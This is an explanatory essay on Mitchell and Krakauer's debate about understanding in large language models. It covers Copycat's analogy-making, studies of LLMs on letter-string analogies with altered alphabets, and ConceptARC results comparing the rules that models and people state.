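# Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer on understanding in large language models

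## What the 2023 paper says about understanding

Large language models (LLMs) are neural networks that learn from large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text or a hidden one. Researchers disagree about whether such a network can understand language or only produces text that reads as if it did. In March 2023, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and the evolutionary theorist David Krakauer addressed this dispute in *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models*, a five-page article in the journal PNAS. Both work at the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico, which studies complex systems, and Krakauer was its president at the time. The article surveyed the arguments on each side and explained why the usual tests could not settle the matter, but reported no new experiments. It used little of the vocabulary of complexity science. The complexity science in their account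 comes from Mitchell's research on analogy and from a paper on emergence that the two published with a co-author in 2025.

An LLM works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. During training, the network receives text with a piece missing, usually the next token, and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training procedure then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that govern its calculations, so that the correct token gets a slightly higher probability next time. Mitchell and Krakauer describe the network that results from a very large number of these adjustments as a statistical model of how the words and phrases in its training text go together. Two of the models they considered, OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, had 175 billion and 540 billion weights. Developers usually train the network further. Human raters mark which answers they prefer, and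 the network learns to give more answers of that kind (Keller and Eisenmann, *Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026). Reasoning models also learn to write out intermediate steps before they answer.

### The two camps

One camp in the article holds that LLMs understand language, though not yet as well as people do. Some of its members base this on conversations with the models. The AI researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas, for example, wrote that systems like Google's dialogue model LaMDA understand many concepts "in a very real sense". Others argue that a word gets its meaning largely from its relations to other words and ideas, which a network could learn from text. Test scores also support this view, since PaLM often equaled or beat people on GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

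The other camp argues that a network trained on text learns the form of language but not its meaning. Mitchell and Krakauer illustrate this with the word "tickle". An LLM can use the word correctly, but it has no body and has never felt a tickle. On this view, understanding the word means connecting it with the sensation. One skeptic in their survey thinks it is a mistake even to ask whether an LLM understands, because it is more like a library or an encyclopedia than an agent.

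Skeptics also attribute the models' apparent understanding to the Eliza effect, the human tendency to credit a machine with understanding on the faintest sign of humanlike language. The effect is named after Eliza, a simple chatbot Joseph Weizenbaum built in the 1960s. People who typed to it came to believe that it understood them. The effect is a good reason to distrust impressions from conversation, but it doesn't affect scores on a test with an answer key, so skeptics need a separate argument about those.

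Mitchell and Krakauer cite a 2022 survey of 480 natural-language-processing researchers, who were split almost evenly. 51% agreed that some model trained only on text could, given enough data and computing power, understand language "in some nontrivial sense". The statement was about what is possible in principle, so a respondent could agree with it and still think that no existing model understood anything.

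A later survey suggests less skepticism, though the change is smaller than it first appears. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) reports 303 complete responses collected between November 2024 and January 2025. Only 36% of respondents marked language understanding as something current LLMs lack, which Højer and colleagues describe as a change since 2022. But respondents to the later survey were asked about existing systems and could tick items on a list, and an empty box is weak evidence of a belief. On the same list, 47% left "embodiment" unticked, although chatbots have no bodies. Only 29% agreed that current LLM systems were intelligent.

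### The argument against trusting test scores

The article's case against reading a high score as proof of understanding is spread over several pages. Put in order, it has three premises and a conclusion:

- Humanlike understanding rests on concepts, which are internal mental models of categories, situations, events and one's own states, linked by causal knowledge.
- LLMs learn correlations among words.
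- With enough weights and enough text, correlations can be sufficient to pass tests that people pass by using concepts.
- Therefore a pass does not show that an LLM has humanlike understanding.

The conclusion is about evidence and does not rule out that an LLM understands. Mitchell and Krakauer also make the stronger claim, in passing, that apart from "limited sparks", LLMs lack the abilities that concepts give people, including robust generalization, analogy and explanation. That was a judgment on the models of early 2023, and the argument above does not depend on it.

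Mitchell and Krakauer use the history of astronomy to illustrate what makes a good concept. Ptolemy reproduced the motions of the planets with epicycles, small circles whose centers travel along larger circles. His scheme gave usable predictions, but it needed a separate set of circles for each planet and did not explain their sizes. Kepler replaced the circles with one ellipse for each planet. Newton then derived the ellipses from a law of gravity that also applies to falling stones. The model became shorter at each step, and with Newton it became causal. Mitchell and Krakauer think human understanding in general moves in this direction, toward models that need little data and make clear what depends on what. An LLM, with its billions of weights, looks more like a very large version of Ptolemy's scheme.

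Mitchell and Krakauer illustrate the premise about tests with the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, in which the test-taker reads a short argument and must pick which of two statements fits it. In one item, the argument is that felons should be allowed to vote, because a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. The statements are "Grand theft auto is a felony" and "Grand theft auto is not a felony". A human reader sees that the car thief is an example of a felon, so the argument depends on car theft being a felony.

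BERT, an early LLM from Google, came close to human performance on this task. In 2019, Niven and Kao found that certain words in the statements, such as "not", helped to predict which statement was correct. A system could use these cues without reading the argument. When the researchers altered the dataset so that the cues no longer helped, BERT's accuracy fell to about 50 percent, the level of random guessing between two options. Machine-learning researchers call this shortcut learning, in which a system uses a pattern in the test data to get right answers without having the ability that the test is meant to measure.

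### How well the premises hold

The premise about concepts is persuasive for science, the source of the planetary example, but less clearly so for everyday understanding. Mitchell and Krakauer concede that humanlike understanding has no rigorous definition, and that cognitive scientists still dispute how far concepts are innate and how far they depend on the body, language and culture. People also fall short of the ideal. Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, note that people make formal errors all the time, and that someone who excels at logic may be a horrible composer, yet nobody concludes that people cannot think.

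This suggests that understanding comes in degrees, and the planetary example fits that reading better than a yes-or-no one. Kepler understood something about planets before Newton explained the cause. Freeborn (2026) takes a similar position in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, arguing that a system understands a property of something when it contains an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, has a stable connection to the thing and supports reliable prediction. Freeborn argues that deep learning systems often meet this standard but fall short of scientific understanding because their models unify little and do not explicitly reduce one thing to another. Much of what Mitchell and Krakauer say about compression is compatible with this account, as a description of the highest degrees of understanding.

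The premise that LLMs learn correlations among words accurately describes the training signal, but the article is too quick to apply it to everything inside the trained network. Van Dijk and colleagues list Mitchell and Krakauer among those who hold, in a weak form, that next-word prediction is all an LLM does. They reply that a network may need to represent a good deal to predict well. For example, a network can better complete "The capital city of the Netherlands is" if it parses the phrase correctly and has stored a relation between the country and Amsterdam. Keller and Eisenmann compare the training objective with evolution, whose simple pressures to survive and reproduce led to territory and social bonds. They also cite work that traced the calculations inside the model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the network first activated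 features for Texas and then reached Austin. This is one narrow case, and the tracing method works for only some prompts, but it shows that simple training does not imply simple processing. Studies of internal world models also support this point.

Nissani (2025), in *Large Language Models Understanding*, defends the skeptical side of this premise with a thought experiment. In it, two communities, such as humans and intelligent ants, live in worlds so different that they share no concepts. By chance, both have the same number of concepts, the same list of words and the same probabilities for which word follows which context. An LLM that learns those probabilities cannot determine from them whether a given word refers to something in the human world or the ant world. Nissani concludes that the LLM's words are detached from their meanings.

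Nissani's argument depends almost entirely on the supposition that two bodies of text could match in every context. Nissani allows that this coincidence may be extremely improbable and needs only that it be possible. But if the texts did match, the two worlds they describe would have to share a great deal of structure, and a network that learned the text could still learn that structure. It would have no way to attach the structure to one world rather than the other. This gap is real, and is the same as in the tickle example, but it is narrower than having no understanding at all in Mitchell and Krakauer's sense, which depends mostly on relations among concepts and knowledge of causes. The argument also assumes training on text alone, whereas many of the strongest LLMs now take in images and sound as well.

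The premise that a model can pass human tests by using correlations certainly holds for BERT on the felons task. Mitchell and Krakauer extend it to larger models by arguing that a network with hundreds of billions of weights can store far more correlations than BERT could, including subtle ones that no person would notice. They suggest that any test may contain such correlations. But a larger network also has more capacity to learn the relation that the test is meant to measure.

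No result can refute the claim that a test may contain a shortcut nobody has found. If an LLM passes a harder test, the skeptic can say the same of that one. Keller and Eisenmann complain that critics who treat thought as all-or-nothing count each failure as decisive and dismiss each success as memorization. The worry can be tested once somebody names the suspected cue. Niven and Kao named cue words, and their explanation would have failed if BERT had kept its score on the altered items. A general suspicion of shortcuts is a good reason to build such altered tests, but it is not enough to disregard the results once a model has passed many of them.

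Failures need to be interpreted as carefully as successes. Keller and Eisenmann describe a test of whether someone can track another person's false belief. A character finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate", and the test-taker must say what the character thinks is in it. GPT-3.5 could pass standard versions of such tasks. In 2023 Ullman changed the story so that the bag was transparent and the character could see the popcorn. The model often missed the difference, which suggests that it relied on another shortcut. But in 2025 Pi and colleagues found that many such errors disappeared when the story spelled out what these details imply, for example that one can see into a transparent bag. They interpreted this to mean that the models had more trouble with the physical situation than with beliefs. Test scores (performance) had first led observers to overestimate the models' underlying ability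 (competence), and then to underestimate it.

### Defining understanding by what a system does

Some critics reject the step from the premises to the conclusion because they think there is no hidden fact about understanding for a test to miss. Van Dijk and colleagues take a pragmatic position drawn from philosophers such as Daniel Dennett and Richard Rorty. Nobody observes another person's understanding directly. People attribute beliefs and desires to each other because this helps them predict behavior. For example, when they see someone running toward a bus stop, they assume the person wants to catch the bus and expect a wave to the driver. If attributing beliefs and desires to an LLM helps people predict and explain its behavior, they have a reason to do so.

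BERT shows how demanding this standard can be. Anyone who attributed an understanding of arguments to BERT would have wrongly predicted a steady score after the change to the dataset. So someone who holds the pragmatic view can agree with Mitchell and Krakauer about particular models while rejecting their talk of what lies behind the behavior. Van Dijk and colleagues also grant that scientists may want more than everyday usefulness, such as an explanation that is simple and fits with other theories, which is the sort Mitchell and Krakauer are asking for.

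Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, turn the behavioral view into a definition. They call Mitchell and Krakauer's article a comprehensive survey and observe that it offers no definition of its own. Theirs starts from a subject, which they represent as a set of questions, a probability of drawing each question, and a scoring rule that gives every answer a mark between 0 and 1. "I don't know" counts as an answer and sometimes deserves a high mark. A mark of 0 means that the answer is ridiculous. A system understands the subject if it meets two conditions:

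- Its average mark is at least a passing grade, for example 0.7.
- Its probability of giving a ridiculous answer is below a very small limit, for example 0.001.

An examiner cannot ask every question, so the definition requires random sampling, and the limit on ridiculous answers means the sample must be large. If the limit is one in 1,000, a system must answer about 3,000 random questions without a ridiculous answer before the examiner can be 95% confident that it is under the limit, since 0.999 to the power of 3,000 is about 0.05. The examiner can ask fewer questions if the system explains its answers, because a good explanation of one answer also covers many similar questions. By this standard, Leyton-Brown and Shoham judged that the LLMs of 2024 understood some very narrow subjects, such as the capitals of countries, but no broad ones.

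The definition deals with shortcuts like BERT's. Leyton-Brown and Shoham require that if a question belongs to a subject, its natural rephrasings belong to it too, so a system that depends on a cue word will fail on part of the subject. Nobody needs to inspect the system's internals. But the definition cannot distinguish between two systems that give equally good answers for different reasons, and many people feel that this difference matters.

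*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) uses an example to isolate that disagreement. Two programs predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP uses a table of measurements and gets 83% of the test items right. EQUATION multiplies half the gravitational acceleration by the square of the time, ignoring air friction, and gets 76% right. Someone who thinks performance constitutes understanding will prefer LOOK-UP, while someone who thinks understanding consists in the right internal model, and that performance is only evidence of it, will prefer EQUATION. They could disagree in this way even if they agreed on every fact about the programs.

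Mitchell and Krakauer are among those who judge understanding by looking for an internal model, while Leyton-Brown and Shoham are among those who look at performance. In practice, the two approaches differ less than they seem to, because a sufficiently broad test of performance also favors the program with the better model. For example, if the test includes a time that is missing from the table, LOOK-UP fails and EQUATION succeeds. The approaches disagree however broad the test is only if the table covers every question anyone could ask.

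### Three questions and several modes of understanding

Mitchell and Krakauer close with three questions. The first is whether talk of understanding in LLMs is a category error, which mistakes links between words for links between words and experience. Test scores cannot answer this, since it depends on whether experience belongs in the definition of understanding. The second is whether LLMs form something like human concepts even without physical experience, and whether larger models form better ones. This is an empirical question about what is inside the networks. The third is whether correlations on a huge scale could be functionally equivalent to human understanding, or could even support forms of reasoning that people cannot follow. They also ask whether it would then still make sense to call the solutions shortcuts.

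That last question has become more pressing. Keller and Eisenmann note that LLMs performed at gold-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The contest sets new problems every year, so the models cannot have succeeded by recalling stored answers. A "shortcut" that works on unfamiliar algebra and geometry proofs is hard to distinguish from an ability.

Mitchell and Krakauer propose that there may be several modes of understanding. They point to AlphaZero and AlphaFold, DeepMind's systems for chess and for protein structure, which predict better than any person and seem to do it in an alien way. They expect different modes to suit different problems. Statistical models would do best where a task needs a lot of recorded knowledge and performance matters most, and human intelligence would do best where knowledge is scarce and causal mechanisms are strong. They give no test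 for this forecast, and the Olympiad result fits it poorly, because a contest problem is short and new and rewards strict reasoning more than stored knowledge. Their proposal that understanding has more than one form does not depend on the forecast, but it leaves open how to tell a new mode of understanding from an absence of understanding. For this, they call for methods that reveal the mechanisms inside a system.

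Six days after the article appeared, Krakauer answered "Yes and no" in the Nautilus interview *Does GPT-4 Really Understand What We're Saying?* (2023). He accepted that LLMs understand in the sense of coordinating, as when one person asks for a spoon and another passes it. He thought they probably lacked constructive understanding, which a student shows by learning calculus and then applying it to a problem the teacher never mentioned. He also contrasted the parsimony of science, which explains much with little, with the "megamony" of machine learning, which uses vast resources.

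Krakauer went further in the interview than the article does on one point. He said that a person who hears about a trolley rolling toward a cat pictures the physics of the scene, while GPT-4 has no physics model, or at least doesn't access one that may be implicit in its data. To support this, he predicted that GPT-4 would make something up if asked which physics model it had used to answer. But that would test whether GPT-4 can report on its own workings. A bad report would be weak evidence that it has no physics model, since a person can catch a ball without being able to state the mechanics.

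Later authors have cited the article for different purposes. Nissani cites it for the even split among researchers before arguing that one side is simply right. Højer and colleagues list it among works that treat reliance on surface patterns as evidence against understanding, which reflects its argument about tests but omits its proposal of several modes of understanding. Keller and Eisenmann use its description of understanding as causal knowledge about concepts, and conclude that it is premature to dismiss the possibility of understanding in LLMs. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a graduate-course textbook by Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, gives one section to the skeptical case and another to the replies. The question about concepts is also still open. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?*, a preprint from January 2026, points out that researchers have had to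 ask the same thing about animals and infants.

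## Analogy: the Copycat program and the dispute over letter puzzles

People can use a concept in a new situation only if they find something familiar in that situation. Mitchell has studied this process since the 1980s as analogy, which means seeing that two situations share a structure and using one to deal with the other. Krakauer's calculus student makes an analogy by recognizing that an unfamiliar problem has the same form as a known one. Mitchell and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter built a program called Copycat that decade to model how people make analogies. Hofstadter and Mitchell (1994), in *The Copycat Project*, argue that understanding a situation means activating the few concepts that fit it and using them to pick out the main objects, roles and relations. The concepts must also be flexible, which analogy shows especially clearly.

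Copycat solves puzzles about strings of letters. For example, if aabc changes to aabd, what is the same change to ijkk? Replacing the last letter with its successor gives ijkl, but this ignores the doubled k. Many people prefer ijll, which treats the pair as one unit. Others also match the doubled a with the doubled k. Because these pairs are at opposite ends of their strings, the c then corresponds to the i and the alphabet runs backward, so the i changes to its predecessor, giving hjkk. These answers replace concepts with related ones (letter with group, rightmost with leftmost, successor with predecessor), which Hofstadter and Mitchell call slippage.

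The puzzles are deliberately small. "Successor" stands in for any relation between things, such as "parent of" or "employed by". Hofstadter and Mitchell also ruled out puzzles that depend on arithmetic facts, such as t being eleven letters after i, and this rule became important 30 years later.

### How Copycat works

Copycat's permanent knowledge is a network of about 60 concepts, including the letters, "successor", "leftmost", "group" and "opposite". Each concept has an activation, a number that measures its current relevance. Activation spreads to neighboring concepts and fades with time. The shorter the link between two concepts, the more easily the program replaces one with the other, a change called slippage. Link lengths change during a run. For example, when "opposite" becomes active, the links between left and right and between successor and predecessor shrink. Each concept also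 has a fixed depth, which is roughly its distance from what is directly visible in the puzzle. Deep concepts stay active longer and resist slippage, because Hofstadter and Mitchell think a good analogy keeps deep concepts and lets shallow ones change.

The workspace holds the strings and whatever structure the program has built on them so far. At the start, it contains little more than the letters. Later the program adds bonds between neighboring letters, groups of bonded letters, and bridges that match a letter or group in one string with its counterpart in another.

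Small pieces of code called codelets build and destroy these structures. One codelet may propose a bond between two neighboring r's, another may check how well the bond fits with existing ones, and another may build it. The program picks the next codelet at random from a pool, favoring those with higher urgency. If it always picked the most urgent codelet, it would never explore less obvious ideas. A new structure activates the matching concept in the network, and an active concept adds codelets that search for more examples of it.

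The temperature starts at its maximum of 100 and measures how little order the program has found. It falls as codelets build strong structures that fit together, and it rises when structures break. It also sets how random the codelets' choices are. Suppose one letter has twice the weight of another when a codelet chooses between them. At a middling temperature, the codelet is twice as likely to choose it. At a high temperature the odds are nearly even, and at a low one they are much better than two to one. The search therefore starts broad and narrows as the program settles on an interpretation.

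### What xyz becomes

Mitchell and Hofstadter (1989), in *The Role of Computational Temperature in a Computer Model of Concepts*, follow one run of Copycat on the puzzle "If abc changes to abd, what does xyz become?" Codelets first build successor bonds, and the temperature drops to 76 and then 71. They then group abc and xyz as rising sequences, match a with x, b with y and c with z, and form the rule "Replace the rightmost letter by its successor". The temperature is now almost zero, but z has no successor because the alphabet in these puzzles does not wrap around.

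The impasse raises the temperature back to 100, so established structures can break. It also activates the concept of Z, and the activation spreads to "last in the alphabet" and from there to "first in the alphabet". After some failed attempts, a codelet starts a bridge between the a in abc and the z in xyz. The bridge requires two slippages, from first to last and from leftmost to rightmost. Other codelets then regroup xyz as a sequence that runs backward from z, and the temperature falls again. The rule becomes "replace the leftmost letter by its predecessor", and the answer is wyz.

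| Answer | Rule | Weakness or strength |
|---|---|---|
| xya | Replace the last letter with its successor in a circular alphabet | Many people give it, but the puzzle excludes it |
| xyd | Replace the last letter with d | Copies the letter d and ignores its relation to c |
| xyz | Replace every c with d | Changes nothing, as xyz has no c |
| yyz | Replace the first letter with its successor | Reverses the position but not the alphabetical direction |
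| wyz | Replace the first letter with its predecessor | Reverses both |

The puzzle has no official answer. Mitchell and Hofstadter favor wyz because a single idea explains the whole change, that the two strings are at opposite ends of the alphabet. Copycat seldom produced wyz and more often answered xyd, xyz or yyz.

Copycat has no central controller. Mitchell made this the theme of *Analogy-Making as a Complex Adaptive System* (2001), which she wrote for a collection mostly about the immune system. In such a system, very many fairly simple agents produce coordinated, adaptive behavior with limited communication and no central control. Her examples include the immune system, the brain, insect colonies and economies. Copycat's codelets resemble the scouts of an ant column, which determine where the column goes by making short random trips in all directions.

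Copycat is good evidence that a decentralized process can produce an insightful analogy, but much weaker evidence that people think this way. Its designers did much of the work in advance by choosing the concepts, their depths and their links. Copycat also keeps nothing between runs. Burns and Holyoak (1994) pointed out that it solves only letter-string problems, which made it hard to compare with ACME, a rival model of analogy that Mitchell had criticized. The psychologist Keith Holyoak later disagreed with Mitchell about whether LLMs solve these puzzles by analogy.

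### Changing the alphabet

In 2023, Taylor Webb, Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave letter puzzles to GPT-3 and to 57 undergraduates. GPT-3 beat the students' average on most types of puzzle without any training for the task. It also did well on puzzles made of digits, and the researchers concluded that an ability to reason by analogy had emerged in the model.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) tested whether the performance of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on letter puzzles depended on the puzzles' similarity to the models' training text. They reordered between 2 and 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with a list of symbols, and showed the new alphabet with each puzzle. For example, if e and m trade places, the successor of d is m. Someone who understands what a successor is should do about as well with the new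 alphabet as with the usual one. They also gave the puzzles to 263 people recruited online.

On the simplest puzzles, people averaged 75% across all the alphabets, including the normal one. GPT-3 averaged 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People scored about the same on every alphabet, while the models' scores fell on the altered alphabets, most of all on symbols. Harder puzzles added complications such as reversed order or irrelevant letters in between. With three complications, people scored 26% and GPT-4 20%, and the alphabet made little difference to either. The evidence that people are more robust therefore comes mainly from easy puzzles.

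Lewis and Mitchell also tested whether the models could follow the new alphabets, by asking which letter came before or after a given one. GPT-4 answered at least 97% of these questions correctly in every condition. GPT-3 answered 82% correctly when asked for the next letter and the letters involved had moved, so some of its errors on the puzzles may come from trouble following the new order.

Their results on other kinds of analogy are more mixed. In a digit matrix, the solver finds the pattern in a three-by-three grid and fills in the missing cell. GPT-4 scored 81% on the original version and people scored 72%. Replacing the digits with symbols hardly affected GPT-4, which still scored 79%. But when Lewis and Mitchell moved the gap from the bottom right corner to a random cell, GPT-4 fell to 48%, while people scored 77%. A gap at the end may have been easier for GPT-4 because it could fill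 it by continuing the text, as it does in training.

In the story test, participants choose which of two stories has the same causal structure as a source story. In one source story, a mule suspects that some pears are rotten and wants to find out, but can't reach them. In the correct match, a girl suspects that some records are bad and wants to buy them to check, but can't afford them. In the wrong match, she wants the records, can't afford them, and then decides they are probably boring. GPT-4 got all 18 items right when the correct story came first and 13 when it came second. People scored 78% in either order.

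GPT-4 still scored higher than people on the stories overall, at 86%. But Lewis and Mitchell noticed that the correct stories often resembled the source story sentence by sentence. When they rewrote the correct stories to remove the resemblance, GPT-4 fell to 72% and people to 70%. With 18 stories, it is hard to tell whether GPT-4's score really fell more than people's did. *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models* (2025) reports that in BERT's internal representations, the source story was closer to the correct match than to the wrong one 78% of the time, although the differences were small. A crude measure of similarity can therefore do quite well on this test, which is another reason to be cautious about the scores.

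### Is the problem counting?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu first replied in April 2024, after an early version of Lewis and Mitchell's study and similar results from Hodel and West. In their published reply, *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2025), they argue that a shuffled alphabet adds a separate difficulty because the solver has to convert letters into positions, which requires counting, and LLMs count badly.

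GPT-4 solved 21.7% of the shuffled-alphabet puzzles. A version that could write and run code did about as well as people, and it used code to look up the letters' positions without being told to. When Webb and colleagues told this version not to run code, it scored 22.5%, so the code made the difference. Letting GPT-4 write out its reasoning helped less and left it below the human level. The code result in the preprint comes from only 120 puzzles, and the researchers graded the answers by hand.

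Lewis and Mitchell answer that nobody needs to know that b is the sixth letter to see which letter follows it. They also cite the old rule against arithmetic in these puzzles. They point out that the code helped less with sorting or repairing a sequence, where converting letters to numbers is less useful.

A solver has to recognize the step in the example and then apply it to the new string. Each side tested a different part of this process. Lewis and Mitchell gave GPT-4 a letter and asked for its neighbor, which it nearly always got right. Webb and colleagues gave it two letters and asked for the distance between them, which was never more than two, and it was right only 10.8% of the time. GPT-4 could apply a step it was given but had trouble identifying one, at least when it had to answer with a number.

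Whether this trouble is a failure of analogy depends on which steps count as part of making an analogy. Webb and colleagues treat converting letters to positions as preparing the inputs, and compare it to the demands that a badly designed test places on a young child. In Copycat, finding the relations between letters is a large part of making the analogy, so on that view the code did some of what the test was meant to measure.

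The code result is still strong evidence against the idea that GPT-4 could only imitate familiar puzzles. Although the program in Lewis and Mitchell's example turns letters into a familiar number pattern, in which 5 6 7 8 becomes 5 6 7 9, GPT-4 chose that restatement itself, and Webb and colleagues note that people also solve new problems by restating them in familiar terms. The result does not show that GPT-4 could do this without the tool, and Lewis and Mitchell had tested it without the tool.

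### Children and later models

Mitchell and three colleagues later added children to the comparison. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?* (Stevenson, Pafford et al., 2026), they gave simple letter puzzles to 62 adults, 42 children aged seven to nine, and four LLMs from 2024. Each group received the same five types of puzzle in the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet and a list of symbols.

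| Group | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

All four models did at least about as well as the children on puzzles in the Latin alphabet, but worse than the children on puzzles with symbols. Stevenson and colleagues also asked the models which letters come one or two places before or after a given letter. Claude 3.5 did about equally well on this in all three alphabets, so trouble finding nearby letters does not explain its drop on the puzzles. Llama had trouble with symbols on both tasks, which fits the counting explanation better. Like Lewis and Mitchell's check, however, this one did not test whether the models could identify the relation between two letters.

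Results also vary between models on related tasks. The survey *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) describes a test in which the solver must express a relation between word meanings as a pattern of meaningless characters. Claude 3 performed at the human level, but GPT-4 and Llama 405B did not.

These scores are a poor guide to the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026. Lewis and Mitchell used simple prompts and left reasoning models to future work, and Stevenson and colleagues limited each answer to ten tokens, too few to write out steps. GPT-4 improved when it could write out its reasoning or run code, and many current models can do both, so they would probably score higher on these puzzles.

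In an interview with Benjamin Riley, *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human* (March 2026), Mitchell said that dealing with novelty takes something like a world model, or a collection of them, and that analogy is "very much part of that". She did not think LLMs had this capacity yet, and she was agnostic about whether intelligence requires a body. The letter puzzles support her view for models up to 2024 that had to answer immediately. The 2025 Olympiad result is evidence against a sweeping version of that view, although contest mathematics has clear rules and plenty of written practice material.

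## Abstraction: what ConceptARC measures and how models score

An analogy between two situations depends on an abstraction, a general idea that applies to both although their details differ. In the letter puzzles, the main abstraction was "successor". Mitchell's later experiments cover many more, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". They use a kind of puzzle that the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019 with the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, now also called ARC-AGI-1).

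An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. In every pair, the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule, apply it to a new grid and produce the result, which must be right in every cell. A grid can have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell is one of ten colors. Chollet meant the puzzles to require only knowledge that people are born with or acquire very early: that the world consists of objects, that quantities can be compared, and that shapes can be symmetrical or contain one another.

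Solving one such puzzle is weak evidence that the solver has the concept behind it. Suppose the rule is to keep the most common kind of object, and in every example those objects are also the largest. A solver that compares sizes will get the right answer without counting. Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023), in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, concluded that a test of a concept needs many puzzles that use it in different ways.

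### The benchmark and its first results

ConceptARC covers 16 concepts, with 10 puzzles for each concept and three test grids for each puzzle. Later papers count the 480 test grids as 480 tasks. In one puzzle about sameness, the solver keeps only the objects that have the same shape. In another, the solver keeps the lines that run in the same direction. In a third, the solver copies both halves of the grid if they are identical and only the left half if they are not. Moskvichev and colleagues made the puzzles by hand and tried to keep them easy for people, because many of Chollet's are hard.

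Mitchell and her colleagues tested people online and kept the results of 415, excluding 67 others who failed very simple puzzles or gave nonsensical explanations. Solvers had three guesses for each grid. People averaged 91% accuracy, with a range of 83% to 97% across concepts. GPT-4, which received the grids as text, averaged 19% and never exceeded 33% on any concept. The program that won a 2020 ARC contest averaged 51%. It searched through combinations of 142 grid operations that its programmer had written by hand, which means the programmer had already done much of the abstraction.

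The gap between people and LLMs on ARC closed quickly once reasoning models appeared. In late 2024, a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 scored 88% on a set of ARC puzzles that Chollet's team had kept off the internet. Mitchell's group then examined whether such models used the intended concepts to reach their answers.

### Asking for the rule as well as the grid

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, gave ConceptARC to o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The models received each grid either as an image or as text, with each color written as a number from 0 to 9. They had one guess and had to state the rule in words along with their answer. In some runs they could also write and run Python code. The human results came from the 2023 study, in which people saw images and scored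 73.0% on their first guesses.

| Solver | Text | Text, with Python | Images | Images, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 75.6% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 60.4% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 55.0% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| People | – | – | 73.0% | – |

On text, o3 scored slightly higher than people. On images, all three models collapsed, and only o3 recovered much when it could run code.

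The researchers then sorted the stated rules by hand. A correct-intended rule fits the examples and uses the concept the puzzle was built around. A correct-unintended rule fits the examples in some other way, and an incorrect rule does not fit them. Four team members independently sorted a sample of 192 rules, and each pair agreed on about 85% of them on average.

In one puzzle, the solver should remove the top and bottom objects. One person wrote almost exactly that, and Claude's rule was equivalent. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the number that stood for their color, and remove the first two. This rule fits every example, so Beger and colleagues classed it as correct-unintended, but it produced the wrong grid for the test. o3's rule was to delete all the smallest objects, which does not fit the examples.

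The next table gives the rules behind correct grids only. The models worked from text and could run Python.

| Solver | Correct-intended | Correct-unintended | Incorrect | Not classifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

Nearly a fifth of people's rules were missing or too unclear to sort, which makes people look no better than the models in the first column. Of the people's rules that could be sorted, 91% were correct-intended. About 27% of o3's correct grids came with a rule that was unintended or wrong, compared with 9% for people on the same basis. People also mentioned objects and shapes much more often, while the models wrote more about cells, rows and numbers.

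A stated rule might have little to do with how a model found its answer. Beger and colleagues checked and found that the grid matched the stated rule in over 90% of the cases they examined, whether or not the grid was correct. The rules were less stable across runs. When the researchers repeated 48 of the tasks three times, each model's rule got the same classification all three times in only about 55% of cases. The percentages therefore describe tendencies, and a single odd rule is weak evidence of what a model can do.

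### Is an unintended rule a failure?

Beger and colleagues conclude that the text scores overestimate the models' underlying competence at humanlike abstraction. One objection is that the models received the colors as numbers, which have an order, so sorting by color code uses a real regularity in their input. People could not have used it, because they saw colors. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people would take the same shortcuts if they worked from numbers.

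Their data allow a partial answer. In the text runs with Python, o3 produced the correct grid about 96% of the time when it stated an intended rule, but only about 55% of the time when it stated an unintended rule that also fitted the examples. Gemini's figures are nearly the same. The unintended rules were therefore much less reliable for predicting the next grid, as one would expect of shortcuts.

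This is not quite conclusive, because when two rules fit the examples but give different answers on the test, the answer key counts the designers' rule as right by definition. The unintended rules clearly don't match what a person would consider the natural way to continue. That mismatch matters for a system that has to work with people and for any claim that a model reasons as people do, but it matters less for whether the model can form abstractions at all.

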